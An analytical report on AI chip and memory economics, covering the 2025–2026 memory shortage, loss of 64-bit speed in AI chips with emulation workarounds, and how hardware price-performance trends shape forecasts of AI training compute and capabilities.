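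Prices for flash memory, which keeps files when the power is off, suggest how the shortage could end. The contract price of one common flash chip rose 14-fold, from $2.20 in January 2025 to $30.60 in September 2026. Customers then switched to other types, and in November the price fell by 8%, its first monthly fall in 23 months. TrendForce expects flash contract prices overall to start falling in 2027, because Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders while makers increase output by 25% to 30%.

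DRAM prices have not yet started to fall. North American cloud companies bought the server DRAM that some Chinese ones gave up. But Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) reports that some Chinese firms have begun to postpone purchases because of the price. Exame's *Bolha da IA?* (2026) reports that on 25 November Samsung's shares fell by almost 10% and SK Hynix's by 11%, on fears that memory prices would drop.

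Kwak Noh-jung, the chief executive of SK Hynix, argues that the next downturn will be milder than earlier ones because makers increasingly build AI memory to order, so less unwanted stock should pile up (Borecraft, *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of*, 2026). But customers can still order less, as the Chinese cloud companies did with flash, and memory designed for one customer's chip may be harder to resell.

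A price rise does not by itself mean that memory has stopped improving. Suppose the price of a gigabyte normally falls by 20% a year and a shortage makes it four times as high. If the usual decline then resumes, the price takes about six years to return to its starting level. If a glut follows instead, the price could return much sooner. The long-run trend changes only if the yearly decline becomes slower, and two years of shortage are not enough to tell whether it has.

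TrendForce forecasts smaller DRAM price increases through 2027 but no return to the old price level. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly increases of 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% for 2027, which together would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. The evidence so far fits a severe cyclical shortage better than a permanent change in the cost of making memory.

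The shift in which customers memory makers serve first may last longer. Long-term contracts cap the price on nearly half of DRAM purchases, so buyers without them bear more of each increase. TrendForce expects that the supply of PC memory may shrink in 2027 as makers move capacity to servers. Micron has closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand.

AI companies pay the higher memory prices too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure dates from August, before TrendForce lowered its forecasts of that year's memory sales. The shortage slows AI as well as PCs, but cloud companies can outbid laptop makers for memory.

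### Why scientists need 64-bit numbers

A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 32-bit number about seven. If a program adds 0.01 to 1,000,000 in 32-bit arithmetic, the result is still exactly 1,000,000, because the next larger number the format can store is 1,000,000.0625. A simulation that makes millions of small changes to large quantities can therefore produce very inaccurate results.

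Until recently, scientists shared in the progress of AI chips. Nvidia's published specifications show how that changed:

| Nvidia GPU | Year | 64-bit, ordinary circuits (trillion operations per second) | 64-bit, matrix circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 5.3 | – |
| V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| H100 | 2022 | 34 | 67 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 37 | about 37 |
| GB300 | 2025 | about 1.3 | about 1.3 |
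| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 33 |

From the P100 to the H100, 64-bit speed on the ordinary circuits grew by 36% a year, about as fast as 32-bit price-performance. The B200 was barely faster than the H100 on those circuits and slower on the matrix circuits. In the GB300, Nvidia gave up almost all 64-bit speed to make room for more 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 has 200 times the TPP of the P100 but only a quarter of its 64-bit speed, at 5.5 times the price, so it provides about a twentieth as much 64-bit arithmetic per dollar as the P100.

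Peak speed matters less for programs that mostly wait for data from memory. El Capitan, an American supercomputer built with AMD chips, has reached 1.7 million trillion 64-bit operations per second on a standard test that suits matrix arithmetic. On another test, which accesses data more like many simulations do, it reached about 1% of that speed. Programs limited by memory benefit from faster HBM even when arithmetic speed doesn't improve.

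The GB300 is too slow even for many of those programs. It can read 8 terabytes, or a trillion 64-bit numbers, per second. A program that does one multiplication and one addition with each number needs 2 trillion operations per second to keep up, but the chip can perform only about 1.3 trillion. Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, restores most of the lost speed, but its ordinary circuits are no faster than those of the H100 from 2022. Laboratories can also buy from AMD, which has kept much faster 64-bit arithmetic and designed its MI430X partly for scientific work.

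### Getting 64-bit answers from AI circuits

*Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations in Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) describes how demand from AI has led chipmakers to favour shorter number formats. It presents mixed precision and emulation as two ways for scientists to adapt. Some of the co-authors work at Nvidia, which would benefit if scientists needed fewer 64-bit circuits.

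A mixed-precision program does most of its arithmetic in short numbers and corrects the result in long ones. To solve a large set of equations, it finds a rough solution at low precision. It then uses 64-bit arithmetic to measure how far that solution is from satisfying the equations, solves for a correction at low precision, and repeats. El Capitan runs a test of this kind almost ten times as fast as the standard 64-bit one. The method works only if each correction brings the answer closer, which isn't true of every problem.

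Emulation builds long multiplications out of short ones. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with a calculator that takes only two-digit numbers, one can split the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. Multiplying each part of the first by each part of the second gives 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Shifting these products to their proper places and adding them gives the exact answer, 7,006,652. The Ozaki scheme, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, does the same with whole matrices.

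A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits. An 8-bit whole number can hold seven of them plus a sign, so the program splits each matrix into eight slices. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other would take 64 matrix multiplications, but the program can skip 28 that affect only the last digits. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so with 36 multiplications left it could do at most 55 trillion emulated 64-bit operations per second, which is slower than its own 64-bit matrix circuits.

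A newer version needs fewer multiplications because it works with remainders. For example, 52 is the only number below 105 that leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, so those three remainders identify it. The program replaces each large number with a list of remainders, multiplies the matrices once for each divisor, and reconstructs the answer from the results. Doubling the number of digits then roughly doubles the work instead of quadrupling it.

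*Ozaki Scheme II* (Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura, 2025) reports 57 to 80 trillion emulated 64-bit operations per second on Nvidia's GH200, which has a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The GPU's 64-bit matrix circuits peak at 67 trillion, so emulation was at best a little faster. On the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a 64-bit peak of only 1.3 trillion, emulation reached 7.4 to 9.8 trillion. Nvidia claims 200 trillion emulated operations per second for Rubin, six times the speed of the chip's own 64-bit circuits.

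These speeds apply to multiplying large matrices, and the gain in a complete program is usually smaller. Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota (2024) ran a quantum circuit simulation up to 4.3 times as fast with an earlier version of the scheme. Matrices that mix very large and very small numbers need more slices, which slows the calculation. A program that updates a grid one point at a time has no large matrix to multiply, so it gains nothing. The GB300 is much slower than the B200 at 8-bit whole-number arithmetic, so emulation on it has to use 8-bit floating-point numbers, which hold fewer digits each.

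### Replacing the program with a neural network

Weather forecasters have found a more radical solution. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics model that divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. In February 2025 it also put a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into regular service. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It repeats this step, using its own predictions as input, to forecast up to 15 days ahead.

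ECMWF reports that its AI weather model, AIFS, beats its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%, and uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. AIFS mostly does matrix multiplication, so it runs well on AI chips.

The energy comparison overstates the network's advantage, because the network's grid points are about 30 kilometres apart, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics model. A physics model with cells three times as wide has a ninth as many columns of air and can take time steps about three times as long, so it needs roughly 1/27 of the computing. Coarser resolution could therefore account for a factor of about 27 in the thousandfold saving, leaving a factor of about 37 for the method. The thousandfold figure also excludes the energy used to train the network.

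ECMWF still relies partly on hardware that is improving slowly. Its neural network was trained on decades of past weather reconstructed with a physics model, and it starts each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that also depends on a physics model. Climate modellers, whom Thompson and Spanuth listed among those left behind, gain less from neural networks. They want to know how the atmosphere will behave at temperatures for which no records exist, and a network trained on past weather may fail under those conditions.

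### Faster code on the same processor

Many programs use only a tiny part of what a CPU can do. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, multiplied two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an 18-core Intel server and improved the program step by step:

| Version | Time (seconds) | Speed-up over the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,553 | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
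| C | 543 | 47 |
| C, using all cores | 70 | 366 |
| Also dividing the work to fit the caches | 3.8 | 6,727 |
| Also applying each instruction to several numbers | 1.1 | 23,224 |
| Also using special Intel instructions | 0.41 | 62,806 |

At 22% a year, CPUs would need about 56 years to deliver the same gain. But matrix multiplication is unusually easy to speed up, for the same reasons that it suits an AI chip. The starting point was also very slow, because it was written in plain Python, which few people who care about speed would use for this calculation. If a company's program is already in C and uses every core, most of these steps will help only if the work is regular enough. Nobody can repeat the gain, because the last version already reaches about 40% of the server's peak speed.

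### Cheaper rewriting

The cost of programmers' time has kept many companies from making such changes or moving to a different kind of chip. Thompson and Spanuth assumed that adapting code costs $11 a line. At that rate, adapting a program of 100,000 lines would cost $1.1 million, and adapting one the size of Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million.

In their model, this cost adds to the cost of designing the chip. With a tenfold speed-up and CPU progress of 8% a year, the smaller program raises the break-even volume only from 27,000 chips to 28,000, while the larger one raises it to about 467,000. If AI cut the cost to $1 a line, the break-even volume for the larger program would fall to about 67,000.

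In 2026, Bun's developers used AI to help port the program, which runs JavaScript code. Bun is a favourable case because it has a large set of automatic tests that show whether new code behaves like the old. It also runs on CPUs, so its developers did not have to split its work into thousands of parallel steps, as a move to a GPU usually requires. Easier rewriting helps a company whose program could run in parallel but doesn't yet, though not a bank that has to process withdrawals in order.

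Cheaper rewriting would also weaken Thompson and Spanuth's worry that software written for specialised chips will delay the move to whatever replaces silicon.

### How the 2018 predictions turned out

Thompson and Spanuth were right that specialised chips would spread and that cloud companies would rent them to smaller users. Their prediction about manufacturing has been less accurate. They calculated that if costs and sales kept growing at the old rates, the market would be able to support only one leading-edge manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They concluded that manufacturers would have to slow down sharply within about ten years, not that only one would literally remain. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that going beyond 7 nanometres would be worth the money.

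TSMC began volume production at 5 nanometres in 2020, at 3 nanometres in late 2022 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025. The gap between generations has grown from about two years to three, but progress has not slowed for lack of funding. Samsung and Intel still compete at the leading edge.

The calculation failed because sales grew much faster than expected. Thompson and Spanuth assumed that total semiconductor sales would grow 5% a year from $343 billion in 2016, reaching about $560 billion in 2026. TrendForce's forecasts imply that DRAM sales alone will reach about $680 billion that year. Much of that revenue is due to the shortage, and it goes to memory makers, not to the factories that make processors. But TSMC's sales have also risen sharply, and it spent about $41 billion on factories and equipment in 2025.

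Phone sales paid for much of the early 3-nanometre production, since Apple was the first large customer and Nvidia's Blackwell chips still used an improved 5-nanometre process. AI later became the main source of growth. TSMC's high-performance computing business, which includes AI chips and CPUs, made up about 58% of its revenue in 2025, twice the share from phones. Revenue from AI therefore matters more for 2-nanometre production and for expanding 3-nanometre capacity than it did for the first 3-nanometre factories.

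The prediction that specialised chips would use older processes has held mainly for chips with small markets. Groq made its first LPU on a 14-nanometre process, and Taalas made the HC1 on a 6-nanometre one. The best-selling AI chips use processes close to the leading edge, because their sales easily cover the higher design cost. Nvidia moved to 3 nanometres with Rubin, and AMD uses 2 nanometres for parts of the MI455X.

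CPUs also benefit from this spending. AMD chose TSMC's 2-nanometre process for Venice, its 2026 generation of server CPUs, and Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel. This contradicts the step in Thompson and Spanuth's cycle in which specialised chips take money away from CPU development. However, CPU designers must compete with AI companies for factory capacity. In memory, that competition has so far left PC buyers worse off, even though AI spending is also funding new memory plants.

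## How does this change forecasts of AI compute?

Better chips account for only about a fifth to a quarter of the growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI models. Most of the rest comes from companies spending more. If spending stopped growing, further growth in computing power would depend almost entirely on better hardware. A forecaster who assumed the wrong rate of chip progress could then be off by a factor of ten within a decade.

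### Two ways to break down training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. One way to break it down starts with money:

training compute = spending on chip time × operations per dollar × utilisation

Operations per dollar is price-performance multiplied by the number of seconds a chip lasts. An H100 that costs $26,000, lasts four years and performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second can perform about 4.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar of its price. If a company spends $100 million on chip time, not counting electricity, buildings and networks, and achieves 40% utilisation, it gets about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, which would take roughly 61,500 chips three months.

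Vladimir Nesov uses a breakdown of this kind in *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on how long AI training can keep growing. In a comment on the essay, a user called romeo suggested starting with chip factories instead. With utilisation added, that version is

training compute = operations per second per unit of chip area × area of AI chips × share used for one run × length of the run × utilisation

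In the first breakdown, specialisation mainly raises operations per dollar, because shorter number formats and matrix circuits get more calculations out of the same silicon. It can also raise utilisation, for example through faster links between chips. In the second breakdown, it mainly raises operations per unit of area, which romeo estimates have grown about 1.35-fold a year at a fixed number format. Denser transistors contributed a factor of about 1.25 a year and better chip design only about 1.1. Shorter number formats added further gains.

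Only the first breakdown includes prices, and therefore profit margins. Google gets more operations per dollar from its own TPUs by avoiding Nvidia's margin, even if the chips do no more work per square millimetre. So the first breakdown is better for estimating how much computing one company can afford, and the second is better for estimating how much the world's factories can supply.

### How much of the growth comes from hardware

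The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of forecasting notes, lists estimates by Epoch AI that range from 4.1-fold a year for notable models to 5.3-fold for OpenAI's.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, price-performance grows 1.37-fold and utilisation stays the same, spending must grow 3.65-fold, since 3.65 × 1.37 = 5. Because these factors multiply, their contributions are best compared in doublings, or equivalently in logarithms. A fivefold increase is 2.32 doublings and a 1.37-fold increase is 0.45 of a doubling, so hardware accounts for 0.45/2.32, or about 20%, of the growth.

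The table repeats this calculation for three rates of hardware progress. It also shows how much more computing a fixed budget would buy after ten years, and how long a 100-fold gain would take.

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Share of fivefold yearly growth | Compute per dollar after ten years | Time to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Thompson and Spanuth's figure for CPUs) | 5% | 2-fold | 60 years |
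| 37% (a middle value for AI chips) | 20% | 23-fold | 15 years |
| 49% (AI chips bought in 2023–2025) | 25% | 54-fold | 12 years |

Hardware improvements account for a similar share of the growth in actual purchases. In Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, while price-performance rose 2.5-fold. The computing power bought each quarter therefore rose about 40-fold, and hardware improvements contributed 25% of that growth.

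The ten-year figures are scenarios rather than predictions. Even if the 49% trend continues, its growth rate is statistically uncertain (36% to 66%), so the gain could be anywhere from 22-fold to 159-fold. The 8% in the table is also disputed. A CPU buyer with a fixed budget may have gained 23% each year, which would compound to about eightfold over ten years.

If spending on chips stopped growing, hardware progress might slow, because chip sales pay for research and new factories. But weaker demand would also put pressure on Nvidia's profit margins. romeo expects these to fall gradually, giving buyers a one-off gain in price-performance of about fourfold by 2045. Together with denser transistors and cheaper manufacturing, this would keep price-performance growing at about 40% a year. That estimate assumes nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human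 work, before 2045.

### Cotra's forecast

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI and when somebody could afford it. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she expected hardware's operations per dollar to double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, and to level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. She thought this was probably the least informed part of her model.

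She also described how hardware could improve 144-fold in about 20 years:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, including shorter numbers and better links | 6 |
| Chip makers spread research costs over more chips | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over more years | 2 |
| Larger production runs, greater specialisation and more intense optimisation | 2 |

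Twenty years of doubling every 2.5 years would give a 256-fold gain, so the individual factors are a little more cautious than the trend.

Cotra's trend, which implies a fourfold gain in five years, has held up well so far. Based on Epoch AI's price and performance data, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 offers about 3.7 times as much total processing performance (TPP) per dollar as its 2020 A100. Across all spending on AI chips, average TPP per dollar rose 2.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2025, slightly more than the 2.1-fold gain implied by Cotra's rate.

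The forecasts for individual factors have been less accurate. On the GB300, moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers alone gives the full factor of six that Cotra expected from chip design over two decades. Training runs gain less, however, and TPP doesn't fully capture the gain.

The last three factors, which together give an eightfold gain, mostly depend on chip designs changing more slowly, so that makers can sell each design for longer and buyers can keep their chips for longer. That slowdown has hardly begun. Nvidia released three generations of AI chip between 2020 and 2025, and the price per chip rose. Cotra's forecast was right about the last five years because chips got better, and it could be right about the next 15 with gains coming from cheaper chips instead.

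Spending grew much faster than hardware improved. When Cotra wrote her report, the most expensive training run in a published paper had cost about $1 million. OpenAI's GPT-4, trained in 2022, cost about $100 million. Hardware improving at 32% a year would take almost 17 years to deliver a 100-fold gain.

### Heim and the fast lane

In *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Lennart Heim argued that forecasters should assume AI is in the fast lane. Demand for AI was high enough to pay for specialised chips, so its hardware could improve faster than transistor counts grew. He also warned against attributing all growth in AI compute beyond Moore's law to higher spending, because the switch from CPUs to GPUs had also contributed a lot.

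The price data support his advice to keep AI hardware separate from CPUs. However, AI could gain from switching to GPUs only once. Since then, higher spending has accounted for at least three-quarters of the growth in training compute. AI chips have improved faster than CPUs, but not nearly as fast as AI compute has grown.

Heim also wrote that nobody had yet built the AI equivalent of a Bitcoin-mining chip, because there was no single AI calculation to build it around. He thought a chip for one AI design could bring a gain of several orders of magnitude. Taalas's chip with a fixed model partly confirms this, but such chips are still too rare to affect a forecast of total compute.

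### The compute forecast for AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. For its hardware assumptions, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, used a breakdown by chip area and multiplied three yearly growth rates:

- 1.35 for the performance of each unit of chip area
- 1.65 for the chip area produced
- 1.5 for the leading company's share of the world's AI compute

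The first two forecasts have the world's AI compute growing about 2.25-fold a year, and all three have the leading company's growing about 3.4-fold. Hardware accounts for about a quarter of the leading company's growth. Dean separately assumed that price-performance would grow about 1.4-fold a year.

He counted only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000, about a quarter of the H100's, which excludes ordinary CPUs. He took his growth rate for performance per unit of area from a historical trend in AI chips, and checked it by comparing the H100 with Nvidia's Rubin GPU, due three years later. He expected Rubin to be six times as fast with 2.4 times the chip area, so performance per unit of area would be 2.5 times as high, which is growth of about 35% a year. Extrapolating the speed of the whole chip would instead give growth of 82% a year, which wrongly counts the larger area as better technology.

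More specialised designs have only a small effect on this forecast. Dean expected AI companies to start automating chip design in 2027, mostly to make chips for inference. He raised his estimate of average performance per unit of area that year from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, a 9% increase. He also switched from TPP to memory bandwidth when calculating how many copies of an AI a company could run, because bandwidth limits decode.

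Dean anticipated the rapid gains of 2025 but not their full size. His cost estimates imply that a dollar would buy 25% more computing in 2024 than in 2023, and 60% more in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated gains of 23% and 91%. The comparison is rough because Dean included the cost of running the chips, whereas Epoch AI's figures cover only the purchase price.

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that compute growth was mostly on pace with the group's predictions, except perhaps in the largest single training run. The group's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. This estimate is very uncertain because companies publish so little about training compute.

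### Why later forecasts are slower

Two of the three growth rates in the AI 2027 forecast rely on gains that can't last. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so AI companies could expand quickly by taking over existing capacity. He expected growth in chip area to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, as wafer production became the limit. He also expected the leading company's share to reach 15% to 20% by the end of 2027, and growth of 1.5-fold a year from 20% would take it to 100% in four years.

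If chip area grows 1.25-fold a year, performance per unit of area grows 1.35-fold and the company's share stays constant, its compute grows only about 1.7-fold a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, written in May 2025 for an updated AI 2027 timelines forecast, assumes slightly slower growth in training compute from 2028 to 2031, at 1.55-fold a year, after 4.5-fold a year until 2027.

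The same figure of about 1.55 appears in the exchange between Nesov and romeo, who seems to be Dean, and can be calculated in two ways. The first multiplies 1.1-fold annual growth in spending by 1.4-fold growth in price-performance. The second multiplies 1.3-fold annual growth in the chip area that factories produce by 1.2-fold growth in performance per unit of area. Price-performance supplies 77% of the growth in the first calculation, while performance per unit of area supplies only 41% in the second, because cheaper production and lower profit margins raise price-performance without making the chips any better.

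The two calculations agree only if each dollar buys about 18% more chip area every year (1.3/1.1). In another comment, romeo estimates this gain at about 10%, with performance per unit of area growing 1.25-fold. Chip area would then grow only about 1.2-fold a year, and the total would still be close to 1.5. These assumptions therefore affect the total less than they affect how much of it comes from chip area rather than performance per unit of area.

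Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, draws on newer, then-unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. It estimates that global AI compute is now growing about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold historically, and forecasts that growth will slow to 1.25-fold by 2031. The main reason for the slowdown is a limited supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

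This forecast measures compute in gigawatts of electricity, so a more efficient chip doesn't count as more compute. If its growth rates are also in gigawatts, they leave out efficiency gains. Dean's figures for the power needed to match an H100 imply that performance per watt grows 24% a year between 2023 and 2027. Electricity use growing 1.25-fold a year would then mean computing power growing about 1.55-fold a year, the same as in the other forecasts. The same small group of forecasters supplied most of the assumptions, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

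Other models account for AI speeding up hardware progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two of them, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, which divide hardware and software research into many tasks and estimate how fast AI could automate them. If AI did much of the chip design, forecasts based on past trends could be too low. But faster design would do little to relieve a shortage of the lithography machines needed to make the chips.

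### Longer lead times

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that growth in AI compute would slow because each increase in scale has a longer lead time than the last. Lead time is the time between planning an AI project and putting the resulting model into use.

| What a company must do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
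| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors don't know whether a thousandfold increase in compute would pay off, so they are unlikely to fund it all at once. Epoch AI expects them to pay for a smaller increase, wait to see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. The essay estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which lengthens the wait before each decision.

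OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would pass $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would reduce average growth to about 1.5-fold a year and push that date back to about 2035, because the delays add up from one round of investment to the next.

These growth rates are in dollars, so computing power grows faster than they do as hardware improves. If price-performance grows 1.37-fold a year, OpenAI's computing power would grow about 2.1-fold a year with the delays, compared with 3-fold without them. With the delays, hardware progress would account for 43% of the growth instead of 29%, even though chips would improve at the same rate.

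Training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies used more of their chips for training. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024. If its total compute tripled each year, fivefold growth in training compute would push that share to 100% in about 1.8 years. Growth would have to slow before then, because OpenAI also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments.

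The argument's main weakness is that lead times can shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be half as large as it estimated. Investors may also commit money before they see results from the previous round, in which case lead times would no longer slow spending.

Later evidence suggests that some of the estimated lead times were too long. The essay forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, for late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* now lists it at a projected 1.7 gigawatts, or slightly less, in January 2028, about two years earlier.

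### The newest figures

Spending had not slowed by 2026. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and was expected to rise by another 75% in 2026. These figures include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Because memory prices have jumped, the extra money also buys less computing than it would have a year earlier.

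Spending by the leading AI companies is growing faster. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The article projects that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity will grow about fourfold in 2026. If tripled spending brings fourfold growth, better hardware accounts for about 21% of the growth, close to the 20% in the earlier calculation.

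| Measure | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the largest technology companies | 2026, expected | 1.75-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 2026, planned | 3-fold |
| World's AI computing capacity | since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity | 2026, expected | about 4-fold |
| Training compute of the largest language models | estimate listed in May 2025 | 5-fold |

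The figure for the world's capacity comes from Epoch AI. The last row is the least up to date and may no longer describe the largest training runs. The AI Futures Project guessed that none had clearly exceeded GPT-4.5 by early 2026. A company's total compute can keep growing while its largest run stays the same size, because it can use new chips to serve customers, run experiments or generate training data.

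Forecasters therefore need to estimate separately how much compute a company has and how much of it goes into one model. Better data on the second question are starting to appear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

Manufacturing now limits growth as well. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, demand for chips has raised prices by more than greater efficiency would have lowered them. Leaders of AI companies consistently say the bottleneck is the capacity to manufacture AI chips, and an executive at Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips, said that TSMC was reaching its limits. In such a shortage, extra spending partly raises prices instead of producing more chips. A forecast that multiplies planned spending by last year's price-performance would then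 be too high, and the breakdown by chip area is more reliable.

### Using the wrong trend

A forecaster can go wrong by applying a CPU or transistor trend to AI hardware. Price-performance rose 37-fold between Nvidia's P100 in 2016 and its GB300 in 2025. A forecaster in 2016 would have predicted a twofold gain by 2025 using the 8% CPU trend, or a sixfold gain using the fixed-budget rate of 23%.

Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a 23-fold increase over the same nine years. That is much closer, but mostly by luck, because smaller transistors would have contributed only a factor of 2.4 at the 10% a year that Dally credits to them.

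How much this mistake matters depends on spending. Assuming that hardware improves by 8% a year instead of 37% makes a ten-year forecast about 11 times too low. While training compute grows fivefold a year, that puts the forecast about 18 months behind. If spending is constant and only hardware improves, at 37% a year, it puts the forecast seven and a half years behind. The choice of hardware trend therefore matters most for forecasts of the 2030s, when spending growth is likely to be slower.

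### Extrapolating a one-off jump

The switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips made average price-performance jump after mid-2024, so the period a forecaster chooses largely determines the result:

| Period used for the trend | Yearly growth | Gain if it continued for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% | 1.8-fold |
| Whole series, 2023–2025 | 49% | 54-fold |
| Second quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 96% | about 830-fold |

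The first period leaves out the switch to a new generation of chips, and the last consists almost entirely of that switch. Comparing one generation with the next avoids both problems. From the H100 to the GB300, price-performance grew about 42% a year, which would give a 33-fold gain in ten years. *Slowdown After 2028* finds the same rate for complete systems, including buildings and networks. It estimates that a system capable of 10^15 operations per second costs $45,000 with H100s, and that one 2.5 times as fast costs $55,000 with GB200s, two years later.

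Even a comparison between hardware generations can reflect an unusual jump. Dean notes that price-performance doubled in the 16 months between the A100 and the H100, a rate of 68% a year that would produce a 181-fold gain in ten years if it continued. He treated that jump as an outlier and used 1.4-fold growth instead.

Measuring growth over a longer period improves a forecast only if the source of the gain can continue. The rise from the P100 to the GB300 covers nine years, but it includes the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, which chip makers can't repeat. A forecaster can extrapolate the gains from transistors, packaging and manufacturing, and add any further gains from shorter numbers separately, up to a fixed limit. This gives a growth rate for the 2030s below 49%, unless designers find new sources of improvement, but still well above the 8% CPU trend.

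## How does this change forecasts of AI capabilities?

AI systems have improved fairly steadily as companies trained them with more compute, so slower growth in compute would probably slow their progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate that AI able to do month-long tasks could arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The size of any delay depends mostly on whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms without many more chips. There is little evidence that uneven hardware progress makes AI good at some kinds of work and bad at others.

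### Two measures of capability

METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

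The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fitted 1,324 scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points. GPT-5 had scored 150 about 13 months earlier.

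The index reduces all of a model's abilities to one number, leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and leaves out speed and price. It also inherits any errors in the benchmarks. Still, its scores agree fairly well with time horizons, explaining about 85% of their variation on a logarithmic scale.

### Three routes from compute to capability

The evidence is strongest for the effect of larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates which imply that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to the ECI. If better chips raise compute by 37% a year at constant spending, they add about two points a year. At the 8% rate for CPUs, they would add half a point. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so hardware's direct contribution through training is roughly a seventh of that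 rise.

Better performance doesn't always require a larger training run, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks.

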